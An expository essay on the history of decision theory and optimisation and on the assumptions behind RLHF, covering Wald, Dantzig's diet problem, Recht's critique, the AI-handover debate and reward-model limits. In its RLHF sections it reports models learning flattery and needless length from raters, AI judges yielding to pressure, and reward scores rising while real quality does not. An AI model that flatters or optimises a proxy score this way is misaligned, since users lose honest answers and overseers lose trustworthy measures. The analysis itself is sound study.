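Finally, the theorem gives no way to add up the utilities of different people. If Ann's utilities are 1 for a new park and 0 for a new library, and Ben's are the reverse, the two options have equal totals. Doubling Ben's numbers would describe his preferences equally well, but the library would then have the higher total. Somebody has to judge how much Ben's gain matters compared with Ann's before their utilities can be added.

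### Wald's statistics of loss

Abraham Wald, a mathematician who left Vienna for the United States in 1938, put statistics into a similar form. He treated it as a way to choose actions after seeing data, whereas earlier statisticians had mostly used it to draw conclusions about a hypothesis or an unknown quantity. In his scheme, set out fully in *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950), a decision rule assigns an action to every possible result of an experiment, and a loss function scores each action under each possible state of the world. The risk of a rule is its average loss in a given state.

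An inspector might test-fire one shell from a batch to decide whether to accept it. Duds make up 10% of the shells in a good batch and 60% in a bad one. Rejecting a good batch loses 10 units, accepting a bad one loses 100, and a correct decision loses nothing.

| Rule | Risk if the batch is good | Risk if the batch is bad |
|---|---|---|
| Always accept | 0 | 100 |
| Reject if the shell is a dud | 1 | 40 |
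| Always reject | 10 | 0 |

Wald is best known for the minimax principle, which selects the rule whose highest risk is lowest. Of these three rules, it selects rejecting every batch. But if the inspector knows that nine batches in ten are good, accepting every batch loses 10 units on average, relying on the test loses 4.9 and rejecting every batch loses 9, so relying on the test is best. It is also best under minimax if the shells are only for practice and accepting a bad batch loses 10 units instead of 100. The shells and the test are the same in each case. Wald had already written in 1939 that how much each error matters is not a mathematical or statistical question and depends on the purpose of the investigation.

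Current systems retain this approach. When engineers train a language model, they reduce the average of −log *p*, which is an estimate of a risk in Wald's sense. In *The Epistemic Alignment Problem of Machine Learning*, Boge quotes Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's explanation, from their standard AI textbook, that machine learning usually minimises a loss function where economists would maximise a utility function.

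### The cheapest adequate diet

In 1946, colleagues at the Pentagon challenged George Dantzig, a mathematical adviser to the US Air Force, to mechanise the planning of training, supplies and deployment. At the time, planners used ad hoc rules. SIAM News' *Professor George Dantzig* (1994) includes his recollection that "there was no objective function", meaning that no formula scored each possible plan. He considered replacing the rules with such a formula one of his main contributions.

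His method, linear programming, applies when the score and the limits on the plan are all weighted sums. The National Academy of Sciences (2024) states the problem as finding the smallest z = cx such that Ax = b and x ≥ 0. For a diet, x lists the quantities of each food, c their prices, A the nutrients in each food, and b the nutrients a person needs. (Extra variables for any surplus turn "at least" into "exactly".)

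The economist George Stigler had already posed this problem in 1945. He wanted to find the cheapest diet that would keep a 154-pound man healthy, choosing from 77 foods at August 1939 prices. The diet had to supply 3,000 calories, 70 grams of protein, 800 milligrams of calcium, 12 milligrams of iron and set amounts of five vitamins each day. Stigler first removed every food that gave less of each nutrient per dollar than some other food, then experimented with the rest. *The Diet Problem Revisited* (Bassi, 1976) reports that he arrived at a diet of wheat flour, evaporated milk, cabbage, spinach and dried navy beans, which cost $39.93 a year.

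Dantzig's simplex method finds the exact answer geometrically. The diets that meet every requirement form a shape with flat sides, and if there is a cheapest diet, at least one corner is as cheap as any. The method starts at a corner and keeps moving to a cheaper neighbouring corner until there is none. In the autumn of 1947, nine clerks with desk calculators tried it on Stigler's data, which gave nine equations in 77 unknowns. In *The Diet Problem* (1990), Dantzig recalled that they took about 120 person-days and found a diet for $39.69, only 24 cents cheaper than Stigler's. Later accounts of this diet usually list the same foods as Stigler's, but with beef liver in place of the milk. According to INFORMS's *Updated Study Shows Baseline Annual Diet Costs Less for Women Than Men* (2000), an IBM 701 computer solved the problem in 12 minutes in 1953.

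A diet with two foods is small enough to check by hand. Suppose a serving of beans has 200 calories and 10 grams of protein, a serving of bread has 300 calories and 5 grams, and each serving costs 10 cents. A person needs 2,400 calories and 60 grams of protein a day.

| Servings | Calories | Protein | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 beans | 2,400 | 120 g | $1.20 |
| 12 bread | 3,600 | 60 g | $1.20 |
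| 3 beans, 6 bread | 2,400 | 60 g | $0.90 |
| 2 beans, 8 bread | 2,800 | 60 g | $1.00 |

The first three diets are the corners, and the third is the cheapest. If the person cannot face more than two servings of beans, the third diet is ruled out and the fourth becomes the best. Limiting beans to one serving would cost another 10 cents. The calculation gives the price of eating fewer beans, but only the person eating them can decide whether it is worth paying.

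Changing the objective has a larger effect than adding a constraint. Smith (1961), in *The Diet Problem Revisited*, minimised calories instead of cost, reasoning that affluent Americans were more likely to be overweight than short of money. The best diet was 14 ounces of haddock, 40 lettuce leaves, some turnip tops and a little wheat germ, totalling 349 calories a day. Smith had left out some foods as unpalatable. He admitted that these were value judgements and suggested that readers who liked watercress and barley make their own models.

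Dantzig tried to live by such a model in the early 1950s, after his doctor told him to lose weight. He set a limit of 1,500 calories a day and had the computer maximise the feeling of being full, which he defined as the weight of the food minus its water. The first menu included 500 gallons of vinegar, because his data listed vinegar as containing no water. He removed vinegar, and the next menu had 200 bouillon cubes a day. When he asked why the nutritional requirements set no limit on salt, the doctor replied that most people had enough sense not to eat too much. He limited the cubes to three, and the next menu had two pounds of bran. After he limited the bran, the menu had two pounds of molasses. His wife, Anne, then took some ideas from the menus and put him on a diet of her own, on which he lost 22 pounds.

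These are wishes granted literally, the danger Wiener warned about, but they did no harm because Anne heard each menu before she cooked it. Each new limit fixed only one problem by stating something any cook already knew, and the next menu broke another rule that nobody had thought to write down.

The diet problem was still a reasonable one to study. *Are Healthy Foods Affordable* (2025) reviews how researchers now use least-cost diets to find out whether people can afford healthy food at all, as distinct from what they choose to eat. It does not matter for that purpose if the menu is dull. Stigler did not recommend his diet as a menu either. He complained that dietitians who published "low-cost" diets at twice the price were presenting their own judgements about taste and variety as if they were science. He did not object to paying for variety, but he wanted dietitians to admit that including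 it was their choice.

### From a method to a standard of reason

*How Reason Almost Lost Its Mind* (2013), by the historian Paul Erickson and five colleagues, describes how methods like these became a general ideal in the United States during the Cold War. The book contrasts rationality with an older idea of reason, which included judgement, moral reflection and knowing when a rule does not apply. The economists, psychologists and strategists it follows hoped for formal rules that would give the same answer whoever applied them, and that a machine might therefore apply. Such rules were attractive during the nuclear standoff because panic would not affect their results. Many of these researchers were connected with the RAND Corporation, a research institute set up for the Air Force. Richard Bellman also worked at RAND, where he extended optimisation to sequences of decisions with an equation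 that reinforcement learning still uses.

The thinkers studied by Erickson and colleagues disagreed over which rules were rational, and some of the best criticism came from within the group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* describes a perfectly rational agent as one that knows all its options, foresees their consequences and can solve the resulting optimisation problem. Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of AI, argued in the 1950s that nobody meets this standard and that sensible people look for an option that is good enough. The historian Robert Leonard, quoted in a review of *The Irrational Decision*, found that RAND's strategists valued game theory more for qualitative insight, for example into threats, than for numerical solutions.

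*The Irrational Decision* (March 2026), by Benjamin Recht, who works on optimisation at Berkeley, carries the history forward to machine learning. Recht groups four fields under the name "mathematical rationality", which Hedgecock, in *Messy people vs authoritarian systems*, lists as optimisation, game theory, randomised experiments and statistical prediction. Recht thinks they work very well in the right place. His best example is the microchip, whose designers used optimisation to arrange circuits. This produced faster computers, which could then solve larger optimisation problems. He says of Stigler's diet, "You wouldn't call that a diet," in the BCG Henderson Institute's *The Irrational Decision with Ben Recht*.

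Recht gives conditions for telling the two kinds of problem apart, which the programmer Jeremy Kun summarised in a review that April. People must be able to write the problem as an optimisation, with an objective they can state unambiguously, measure, and expect to stay the same over time. Those with a stake in the result must also agree that a mathematical solution is good enough in practice, even if it leaves something out. Cho, in *The Irrational Decision by Recht [2026]* quotes Recht on the difference: "Machines can make decisions. Only people can choose." Recht wants people to decide questions that don't meet these conditions by moral values and experience, and to keep the power to change any rules they adopt.

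The conditions are more useful than the slogan because they explain why the cheapest diet is a good measure of affordability but a poor guide to what to eat. Researchers can agree on prices and nutrients, but choosing a meal also depends on tastes that nobody wrote down. Meeting the conditions is not always enough. Kun works on compilers, the programs that translate code for a machine to run, where the aims (correct, fast, small programs) are clear and measurable. Engineers still rely mostly on rules of thumb because searching for the best possible translation would take too long. The condition about agreement is also strict. Parole boards had no consensus on what parole was for, yet Burgess's tables could still help them decide whom to watch closely.

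### Kun's objection

Kun agrees with much of the book but thinks it blames the wrong thing. The book's examples of failure include school closures during the COVID-19 pandemic, rigid rules in medicine, and policies based on doubtful behavioural economics. Officials could have made all these mistakes with pencil and paper. Kun concludes that "computing is a sideshow", and that the more obvious causes are bad economics, corrupt politics and businesses that put growth above all else. He also finds no evidence in the book that the people who dreamed of a computed utopia in the 1960s and 1970s influenced the officials and executives who now talk about rationality to justify their plans.

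This objection applies to any genealogy that shows a resemblance without documenting the descent. It weakens the claim in the book's subtitle, *How We Gave Computers the Power to Choose for Us*, much more than the conditions, which apply equally to a clerk with a rulebook. Hedgecock supports Kun on one point, noting in a review that Recht does not explore in depth who owns the data and the systems.

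Still, computing matters more than Kun allows. When calculating a single diet took 120 person-days, somebody had to want the answer badly, and people had plenty of time to notice that it was absurd. A calculation that takes less than a second can run for millions of people without anyone reading the results. Kun himself points to research on automated decisions in courts and policing that would have supported Recht's case better than the examples in the book. The line of descent from optimisation is also much clearer for machine learning than for behavioural economics, because engineers still train models by minimising a loss.

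### Human values as an objective

Recht's conditions can be used to criticise alignment if human values don't meet them. A system that optimises needs a score for every outcome it might bring about. The utility theorem provides such scores only for a single person whose preferences satisfy the axioms, and many people's do not. Someone may be unable to rank a career in music against one in medicine, and still be unable to after hearing that the medical job pays £100 a year more. If they had been indifferent, the extra money should have made them prefer medicine, so their preferences seem to violate completeness. Members of a society also disagree with each other, and the theorem provides no common scale for adding up their preferences.

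Developers who write down a score for human values have to settle these questions. Their answer may look like a technical result, which was Stigler's complaint about the dietitians. They also use the theorem backwards. Von Neumann and Morgenstern started from a person's preferences and derived a function, but a developer who starts from a function has no guarantee that it describes anyone's preferences.

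Alignment researchers reply that they have been warning about this for years. Boge quotes Russell's description of the alignment problem as one of having a system that is extremely good at optimising a utility function that "isn't quite right". Russell and Norvig warn in their textbook about utility functions that leave out background social norms, a problem that Dantzig's bouillon cubes illustrate. In *Human Compatible*, Russell proposes building machines that are uncertain about what people want and learn it from their behaviour. Such a machine would have a reason to let people correct it, since a correction is evidence about their preferences.

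The reply answers critics who think the field simply wants to write down the good and maximise it, but it does less to answer the claim that there may be no single correct function. Dantzig wanted something definite, a filling diet that would not make him ill. His formula failed to capture that, but he could have improved it with better information. No amount of information about Ann and Ben would reveal how much Ben's library is worth relative to Ann's park. Even a machine that learns both their preferences perfectly needs a rule for combining them, and people have to choose that rule.

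Refusing to score such things does not avoid the trade-off, though, so critics go too far if they conclude that nobody should ever score them. A hospital that will not put a number on a life still decides how many intensive-care beds to buy, and makes that trade-off where patients cannot see it. An explicit score at least gives them something to dispute. Boge adds that misalignment can come from biased training data or a model's design as well as its objective, so getting the score right would not be enough to prevent it.

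### Handing decisions to AI

In November 2026, leaders of AI companies argued publicly about whether people should hand decisions to machines that decide better than they do. Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. According to Mills, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and others reason that if AI has proved better than people at curing diseases or averting disasters, insisting on human control would be irrational and perhaps wrong. Supporters of this view point to self-driving cars, which they say people should use once statistics show that they are safer.

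This argument from expected utility is a good one for cars, because people can count deaths per mile, nearly everyone wants fewer of them, and that preference is unlikely to change. Government does not meet most of Recht's conditions, because much of politics is disagreement about what to aim for. An AI system's perfect record at preventing crashes would not show how to divide a budget between pensions and schools.

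Amodei made a similar distinction in his reply the same day. He called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He compared the question to old arguments for autocracy, and said he would reject autocracy even if it were more efficient (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He thought letting AI govern was "a terrible idea", but had a mixed view of letting it drive a car, design a cancer drug or write software from start to finish (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'*).

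He also wrote that we should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination" for efficiency or security. Taken literally, this breaks the continuity axiom. Let A be a legitimate and efficient government, B a legitimate but inefficient one, and C an illegitimate one. Continuity requires that some gamble between A and C, perhaps with a 99.9999% chance of A, be exactly as good as B. Someone who would refuse every such gamble, however small the risk of C, has preferences that no utility function can represent. Few people are so strict in practice, since most reforms that make a government more efficient carry some risk of abuse. But "never" may mean that legitimacy determines who is entitled to weigh the benefits, and so can't be weighed as one of them.

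It is hard to limit machines to well-defined tasks and keep them out of government. Mills cites a 2024 essay in which Amodei imagined an economy where AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people, perhaps on a basis "derived from human values". Values would then become an objective for the machine to apply. A society could also hand over one well-defined task after another, each for good reasons, until nobody understood the whole. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears that within 5 to 20 years people will no longer understand finance, politics or science.

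Amodei's rivals sounded firmer. Alexandr Wang of Meta rejected a "handover" of society to AI, and OpenAI's Sam Altman wanted people to keep "agency over the future". In Mills (2026), *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, Amodei accuses unnamed competitors of repeating such slogans without doing anything different in their products. Castro observes that Altman's stated position resembles Amodei's. All these executives sell systems that automate decisions, and Anthropic had listed its shares the week before, so their statements are weak evidence of what their companies will do. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's earlier writing that he supports a handover.

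Other people in the industry expect a handover without claiming that it would be rational. Dean Ball, who leads work on long-term strategy at OpenAI, calls this the "silent consensus". The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus" That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports a lecture in which he said that people share it because they think the outcome is inevitable, and urged his audience to reject it. Teslo's *Handing over humanity* (2026) describes an employee of a large AI lab who said that rule by a benevolent AI was not his preferred outcome, but that he saw no other option once superintelligence arrived. A theory of rational choice cannot settle whether he is right, because he thinks there is no choice to make. The answer depends on what companies and governments can stop, which is closer to the politics and business that Kun wanted Recht to write about.

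## Preference and reward in training from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns people's preferences between outputs into numbers that a learning algorithm can maximise. In February 2025, for example, Lambert asked two chatbots for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. Most readers will prefer one poem to the other, though nobody has a formula for scoring them. In *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023), Lambert, Gilbert and Zick trace the numbers used in RLHF to three older ideas: cost, reward and preference. They argue that engineers who combined these ideas also took over assumptions that had been safe only in the original fields.

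### Three ideas in one number

In control engineering, a cost is a quantity that engineers want to keep low, such as the energy a machine uses to finish a task. They can measure it in physical units, and they usually agree on what counts as success.

The idea of reward comes from the study of animal learning. In the 1890s, Edward Thorndike shut hungry cats in boxes they could open by pulling a loop or pressing a lever, and found that they escaped faster with practice. According to his law of effect, animals become more likely to repeat actions that bring satisfying results. B. F. Skinner later trained rats to press a lever for food. He defined a reinforcer as anything that makes the action before it more frequent. A reward in this sense does not measure how good an action is, since an experimenter can use food to teach a rat a pointless habit as easily as a useful one.

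A preference is a relation between options in which someone likes one better than another. A single preference gives the order of the options but not how much more the person likes one than the other. Economists used preferences to explain what people buy, and psychologists worked out ways to measure them.

Engineers connected cost to reward in the 1960s, when they began to write about "reinforcement learning" in control systems. This took little mathematics, because minimising a cost is the same as maximising its negative. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues used human preferences to train simulated agents. They asked people to compare short clips of the agents' behaviour, then used a model of the answers as the reward. Other researchers soon applied the method to language models. This method replaced a quantity that engineers could measure in joules with a number inferred from people's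 choices. The learning algorithm works the same way with either, but the inferred number has no physical unit, and it depends on who made the choices and what question they were answering.

### What is left of Bellman's equation

Richard Bellman's equation gives the value V of a situation s:

V(s) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

Here *a* is an action, r(s, a) is its immediate reward, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that it leads to the situation s′. The sum runs over all the situations that might follow. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The value of a situation is the immediate reward for the best available action plus the discounted expected value of the situation that follows.

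Suppose a robot can collect 5 points and stop, or collect 1 point and move to a place where it can collect 6 more. If the discount factor γ is 0.9, moving on is worth 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4 points, so the robot should move. If γ is 0.5, moving on is worth only 4 points, so it should take the 5 points.

The equation assumes that an action has the same expected reward and the same odds of each outcome whenever the situation recurs. Backgammon meets this condition because its rules are fixed and determine who wins. People's preferences may not meet it, because they change with experience.

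In ordinary RLHF, as Lambert and colleagues explain, engineers set γ to 1 and treat a whole answer as one action. Nothing follows the answer, so Bellman's equation reduces to V(x) = max r(x, y), where x is the prompt, y ranges over the possible answers, and the value of a prompt is the score of its best answer. Some training algorithms still estimate values partway through an answer, but RLHF drops most of Bellman's method for planning ahead. It keeps the idea of a fixed reward to maximise, so the history of where that reward comes from matters more than the history of the planning.

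Lambert also warns about the word "value", which means expected future reward in Bellman's equation and a moral principle in discussions of alignment. An engineer can improve a model's "value estimates" in the first sense without considering anyone's moral principles, but papers on RLHF use both senses without always separating them.

### From choices to scores

In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed a way to place items on a scale using people's choices between them. He supposed that an item makes a slightly different impression each time someone considers it, that these impressions follow a bell curve around an average, and that people choose whichever item makes the stronger impression at the time. In the simplest version, the probability that item *i* beats item *j* is Φ((μᵢ − μⱼ) / (σ√2)), where μ is an item's average, σ is the spread of the impressions and Φ is the share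 of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. The averages are close if each item wins about half the time, and far apart if one wins nearly every time.

Thurstone used the method to measure how serious students thought various crimes were. He pooled their answers, which meant treating disagreement between students as if it were one student's inconsistency. Engineers who train one reward model on many people's choices do the same.

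Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a similar model in 1952, using a formula that the mathematician Ernst Zermelo had already applied to chess players in 1929. Each item has a positive strength *p*, and the probability that *i* beats *j* is pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ). An item of strength 3 beats an item of strength 1 in three comparisons out of four. Reward models use scores *r* that can also be negative, with p = eʳ. The probability then becomes

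P(i beats j) = exp(rᵢ) / (exp(rᵢ) + exp(rⱼ)) = 1 / (1 + exp(rⱼ − rᵢ)).

Only the difference between scores matters, so adding 100 to every score would change nothing.

To train the model, engineers make the choices that people actually made as probable as possible. As with next-token prediction, the loss is −log P, where P is now the probability that the chosen answer beats the rejected one:

loss = −log [1 / (1 + exp(r_rejected − r_chosen))] = log(1 + exp(r_rejected − r_chosen)).

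If the chosen answer scores 2 and the rejected one scores 1, the probability that a person prefers the chosen answer is 1/(1 + exp(1 − 2)), or about 0.73. The loss is the negative log of that probability, about 0.31. If the person had chosen the other answer, the loss would be about 1.31. The 2023 history prints this formula with the two scores swapped, which would train a model to favour the answers that people rejected. Lambert's textbook has the correct version.

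Each comparison pushes on the difference in scores with a strength of 1 − P, where P is the probability the model gave to the person's choice. The push is 0.27 in this example, 0.5 if the two scores are equal, and 0.01 if P was already 0.99. But the loss does not depend on how strongly the person preferred that answer. Anthropic's early raters marked their preferences on an eight-point scale, from strongly favouring one answer to strongly favouring the other, but the researchers reduced each mark to a winner and a loser.

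### Where one score fails

Suppose three raters rank three answers from best to worst. The first ranks them A, B, C; the second B, C, A; and the third C, A, B. Each rater is consistent, but majorities of two to one prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, so no set of scores for the answers can match all three majority preferences.

The fitted scores are all equal. The best fit makes each answer's predicted number of wins match its actual number, and each answer wins three of its six comparisons, which is what equal scores predict. The model therefore gives each answer in a pair a 50% chance of winning, although one of them actually won 67% of the comparisons. A developer who saw only the scores could not distinguish these raters from a group who found all three answers equally good.

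If 60% of users prefer a brief answer and 40% a detailed one, the brief answer scores higher by log(0.6/0.4), about 0.41. An algorithm that only maximises the score will give everyone the brief answer, however small the gap.

In practice, engineers add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. With a penalty of strength β, training multiplies the original odds of the brief answer by exp(0.41/β). Even odds become 60 to 40 when β is 1, and about 98 to 2 when β is 0.1.

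Mixing the answers pleases fewer people, though. If everyone gets the brief answer 60% of the time, the share of users who get what they want is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52%, compared with 60% if the answer is always brief. Mixing does give the minority its choice some of the time, which is one reason to want proportional representation, the aim of *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025). For this disagreement, it is better to ask each user which kind of answer they want.

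When people compare three options, a reward model can give the highest score to one even though a majority prefers another. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example with five people and three colours. Two people rank red first, then green, then blue. The other three rank blue first, then red, then green. If each colour gets a point whenever somebody prefers it to another colour, red gets 7 points, blue 6 and green 2. This is the Borda count, a voting rule from the eighteenth century. A reward model produces the same ranking if it can give each option any score and is fitted to all the comparisons. If green, which nobody ranks first, were removed, blue would win by three to two.

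### Arrow's theorem and unanimous raters

In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that every way of combining rankings has some defect of this sort. Suppose at least two people rank three or more options, and a method has to produce a group ranking whatever their rankings are. The group ranking must place A above B if everyone prefers A to B, and its order of A and B must depend only on how people rank those two. The only methods that meet these conditions make one person a dictator, whose preferences always prevail.

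RLHF fails the condition that the ranking of two options should depend only on those two, as the effect of green shows. Many elections fail it too, since a minor candidate can change who wins, so the theorem does not show that RLHF is useless. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) calls such results "suggestive but not directly dispositive" for reward models. Arrow considered only rankings. A developer could also collect data on how strongly people feel, but using it would require a way to compare one person's feelings with another's.

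The theorem does count against a 2018 paper's claim, quoted by Lambert and colleagues, that reward modelling is "agnostic to the ethical paradigm" if people supply enough feedback. The algorithm accepts choices made for any reason, but more feedback from the five people would not determine whether red or blue should win. Whoever chooses the loss function is therefore choosing a voting rule.

*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) showed that a reward model can overrule raters who all agree, when the reward is a weighted sum of an answer's features. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, proved that this can still happen with more flexible formulas, including simple neural networks. Ranking two nearly identical answers correctly barely reduces the training error, so the best overall fit may get them wrong if that slightly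 improves the fit on disputed comparisons between very different answers. These examples were constructed, so they do not show how often real reward models make the mistake. Hollender and Kraiczy also proved that, in an idealised setting with evenly spread comparisons, the weighted-sum model agrees with raters when they are unanimous. Developers may therefore be able to reduce the problem by choosing which answers to compare.

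### Ten premises

Lambert and colleagues list four assumptions that academic fields make openly and six presumptions that engineers make in practice. Several are much stronger than anything RLHF needs in order to improve a chatbot:

| Premise | What RLHF needs |
|---|---|
| **Assumptions** | |
| People have preferences and goals | Raters' choices follow some pattern |
| It is possible to quantify and measure all of them | A model can predict choices between answers better than chance |
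| A higher reward means better behaviour | This holds for answers similar to those that raters saw |
| Reward problems have optimal solutions | Some answers are better than the model's present ones |
| **Presumptions** | |
| Finite data are enough to find the optimum in a complex environment | The data are enough to improve the model |
| Changes in preference over time and context do not undermine the reward | Preferences stay stable until developers collect new data |
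| Choices between pairs are a suitable basis for human values | Choices between pairs show which answers people like |
| One model can represent many users by combining their preferences | Users mostly agree, or developers can defend their way of settling disagreements |
| The only preferences in the model come from the data collected for it | Nothing; this is probably false, because reward models usually start as language models trained on other text |
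| Training draws on all preferences equally | Nothing; the standard loss gives more weight to choices the model did not expect |

Critics who refute only the left-hand column have not shown that RLHF fails to make better chatbots. They have a stronger case against companies that describe the result as aligned with human values, because that description relies on that column. But even the weaker requirements can fail if raters' choices do not show what they like or are too unstable to predict.

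### Choices that are not preferences

In the mid-twentieth century, many economists treated people's choices as revealing their preferences. Amartya Sen objected in 1973 that we can infer preferences this way only if we already know why people choose as they do. For example, two prisoners may both refuse to confess because they follow a code against informing, although each would rather go free at the other's expense. An observer who saw only their choices might conclude that each cared about the other's sentence.

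Companies also give paid raters detailed instructions, so a rater who enjoys rude jokes may still choose a polite refusal because the guidelines require it. Lambert lists it as an open question whether these workers follow their instructions or their own values. Following the instructions is not a mistake if the developer wants its policy applied, but the reward model then learns the company's policy as interpreted by its contractors, and "human preferences" is a misleading name for what the model learns.

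Even a sincere preference may be a poor guide to what is good for someone. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, recalls Sen's later point that people adapt their wishes to their circumstances. A patient used to hurried doctors may be content with a poor answer from a chatbot. Li discusses proposals to record people's reasons along with their choices. Recording reasons would help with the rude joke, since the rater could cite the guidelines, but probably not with the patient, who may not know that a better answer exists.

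### Do raters have stable preferences?

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that some ratings do not express a preference at all. They found pairs of similar prompts rated by the same person, and counted a pair as inconsistent if its scores were at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. In one dataset, 136 of 683 pairs were inconsistent, and in another, 240 of 673. One person rated the same exchange, "Hello" and a routine greeting in reply, on three occasions and gave it scores of 10, 50 and 100. Another rated the harm of instructions for defeating a nuclear reactor's safety controls as 100 in one wording and 0 in another.

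These results are more worrying for ratings than for the comparisons usual in RLHF, because a person comparing two greetings does not have to remember how they used a 100-point scale last week. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that raters probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. They are most concerned about subjects such as harm and political neutrality, where people may form a preference only when asked.

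Ghafouri and colleagues also found that removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. The less consistent half of the raters gave prompts harm scores about 13 points lower than the other half did, which the researchers interpret as a bias towards permissiveness. The scale could explain part of this difference, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The researchers leave open whether removing the less consistent raters would produce a better reward model.

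Checks for consistency also miss some disagreements. One rater may always take "helpful" to mean informative, while another always takes it to mean emotionally supportive. If raters disagree only because they understood the question differently, the developer should rewrite the question rather than personalise the model.

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested whether raters notice when someone changes their choice. Fifty people compared pairs of AI answers and then explained their decisions. In 200 cases, the page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. They did not object in 91% of these cases. One participant, who had picked an answer linking Lucifer to the planet Venus, then praised the "specific and accurate information" in the rejected answer, which called Lucifer a planet.

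The experiment is good evidence that people's explanations are unreliable, but weaker evidence that their choices are, because a real RLHF dataset records the first choice without swapping it. A person might choose well and still fail to recognise the chosen answer a minute later. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility, closer to ordinary practice, that changes in a rater's state during a session systematically distort the labels. Developers could test this by showing raters some of the same pairs early and late in the day.

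### How well reward models predict people

In 2023, Lambert and colleagues reported, based on papers published between 2020 and 2022, that reward models agreed with people about 60 to 75% of the time. No single number has replaced that range. Researchers now use several benchmarks, which give very different results.

Reward models score highest on RewardBench, a standard test made up mostly of pairs in which one answer is clearly better. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) lists five strong models scoring between 83.2 and 95.0. People's everyday choices are harder to predict. *DualEval* (2026) compared two reward models with human choices in 891 pairs where the person had a clear favourite. The better model, which was proprietary, predicted 87.5% of the choices in mathematics but only 71.5 to 74.2% elsewhere, while the other, a public model, predicted 57.3 to 70.8%. In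 *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests how well models predict what a particular user wants, no model scored above 76% in any domain.

So the old range still roughly describes ordinary choices outside mathematics. Reward models may still have improved, because disagreement between people limits how accurate a prediction can be. If 70% of people prefer one answer in each pair, a perfect model of the group will predict only 70% of individual choices. Wu's participants agreed with the labels in an Anthropic dataset only 56.1% of the time, while the researchers who made the dataset had agreed with their own raters 63% of the time. To find out how close a reward model is to the limit, a developer needs several people to judge each pair.

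High accuracy also does not guarantee good training. Wu reversed some of the labels in that dataset and trained new reward models on it. Reversing 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. The average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected answers halved when about 16% were reversed for a small model and 33% for a larger one. Reversing half the labels made the data pure noise. Using a model trained on that data to pick the best of 64 answers worked no better than picking at random, according to a model trained on the original labels. But the scores the noisy model gave its chosen answers kept rising as it had more to choose from, so a developer who watched only those scores would have seen steady progress.

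### A proxy for preference

Engineers can reply that a reward model only has to make the assistant better than it would otherwise be. It need not be a theory of human value, so on this view Sen and Arrow refute a claim that engineers did not need to make. Lambert describes the Bradley–Terry formula as a useful approximation that often works well, and points out that the chosen answer need not be correct, only better than the other one. People can usually recognise a better answer more easily than they can write one.

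The reply is right about much of what chatbots do. A company that wants clearer summaries can train on people's choices, then test whether different people prefer the new summaries. It can do this without knowing whether preferences exist before someone asks. Engineers also know that a proxy is reliable only within limits. A model trained for too long on a reward model's scores may get worse in ways the scores do not show, and engineers penalise it for moving away from the original model partly to prevent this.

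The reply is much weaker when developers use the same scores to settle what counts as harmful or politically neutral. New users' approval is not enough in these cases, because a majority can approve of an answer that is unfair to everyone else. People may also approve of an answer that is bad for them. Lambert lists flattery and needless length among the habits models pick up from raters. The economist Albert Hirschman observed that people have preferences about their own preferences. For example, someone may enjoy flattery but wish they didn't.

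### What later methods keep

Developers have replaced parts of RLHF since 2022. Direct preference optimisation, introduced in 2023, drops the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on pairs of answers. It still relies on the Bradley–Terry formula, so it keeps the assumption that one score can explain everyone's choices. Lambert and colleagues add that removing the reward model makes a system's values harder to inspect.

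Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2022, replaces many human choices with written principles. A model criticises and revises its own answers according to principles such as whether the answer encourages violence. It then chooses which of two answers better fits a principle, and these choices train a reward model in the usual way. The public can debate the principles, unlike raters' private reasons. But the principles can conflict, as when one answer is more helpful but less safe than another, so Hollender and Kraiczy treat each principle as a voter. The loss function still determines which principle takes priority.

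AI feedback is also far cheaper. Lambert puts a human comparison at a dollar or more and an AI one at less than a cent. As a rule of thumb, he considers human data noisier but less biased than AI data. Wu's experiments with 15 AI judges show one form this bias can take. Most of the judges detected when someone calmly attributed the wrong choice to them, but the median judge changed its answer 91.4% of the time when openly pressed to do so. Replacing human raters with AI therefore does not remove the need to check whether a judgement stays the same when the circumstances change.

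Rubrics break a judgement into parts. For a request for five obscure museum pieces, a rubric might require exactly five objects from different cultures and give credit for engaging language. An AI judge then checks each item. This records reasons that a simple choice between answers leaves out, but somebody has to choose the weights, as they do when different qualities have separate rewards. If one answer scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.5 for safety, and another scores 0.6 and 0.7, the first wins by 0.70 to 0.65 with equal weights, but the second wins by 0.67 to 0.63 if safety counts twice as much.

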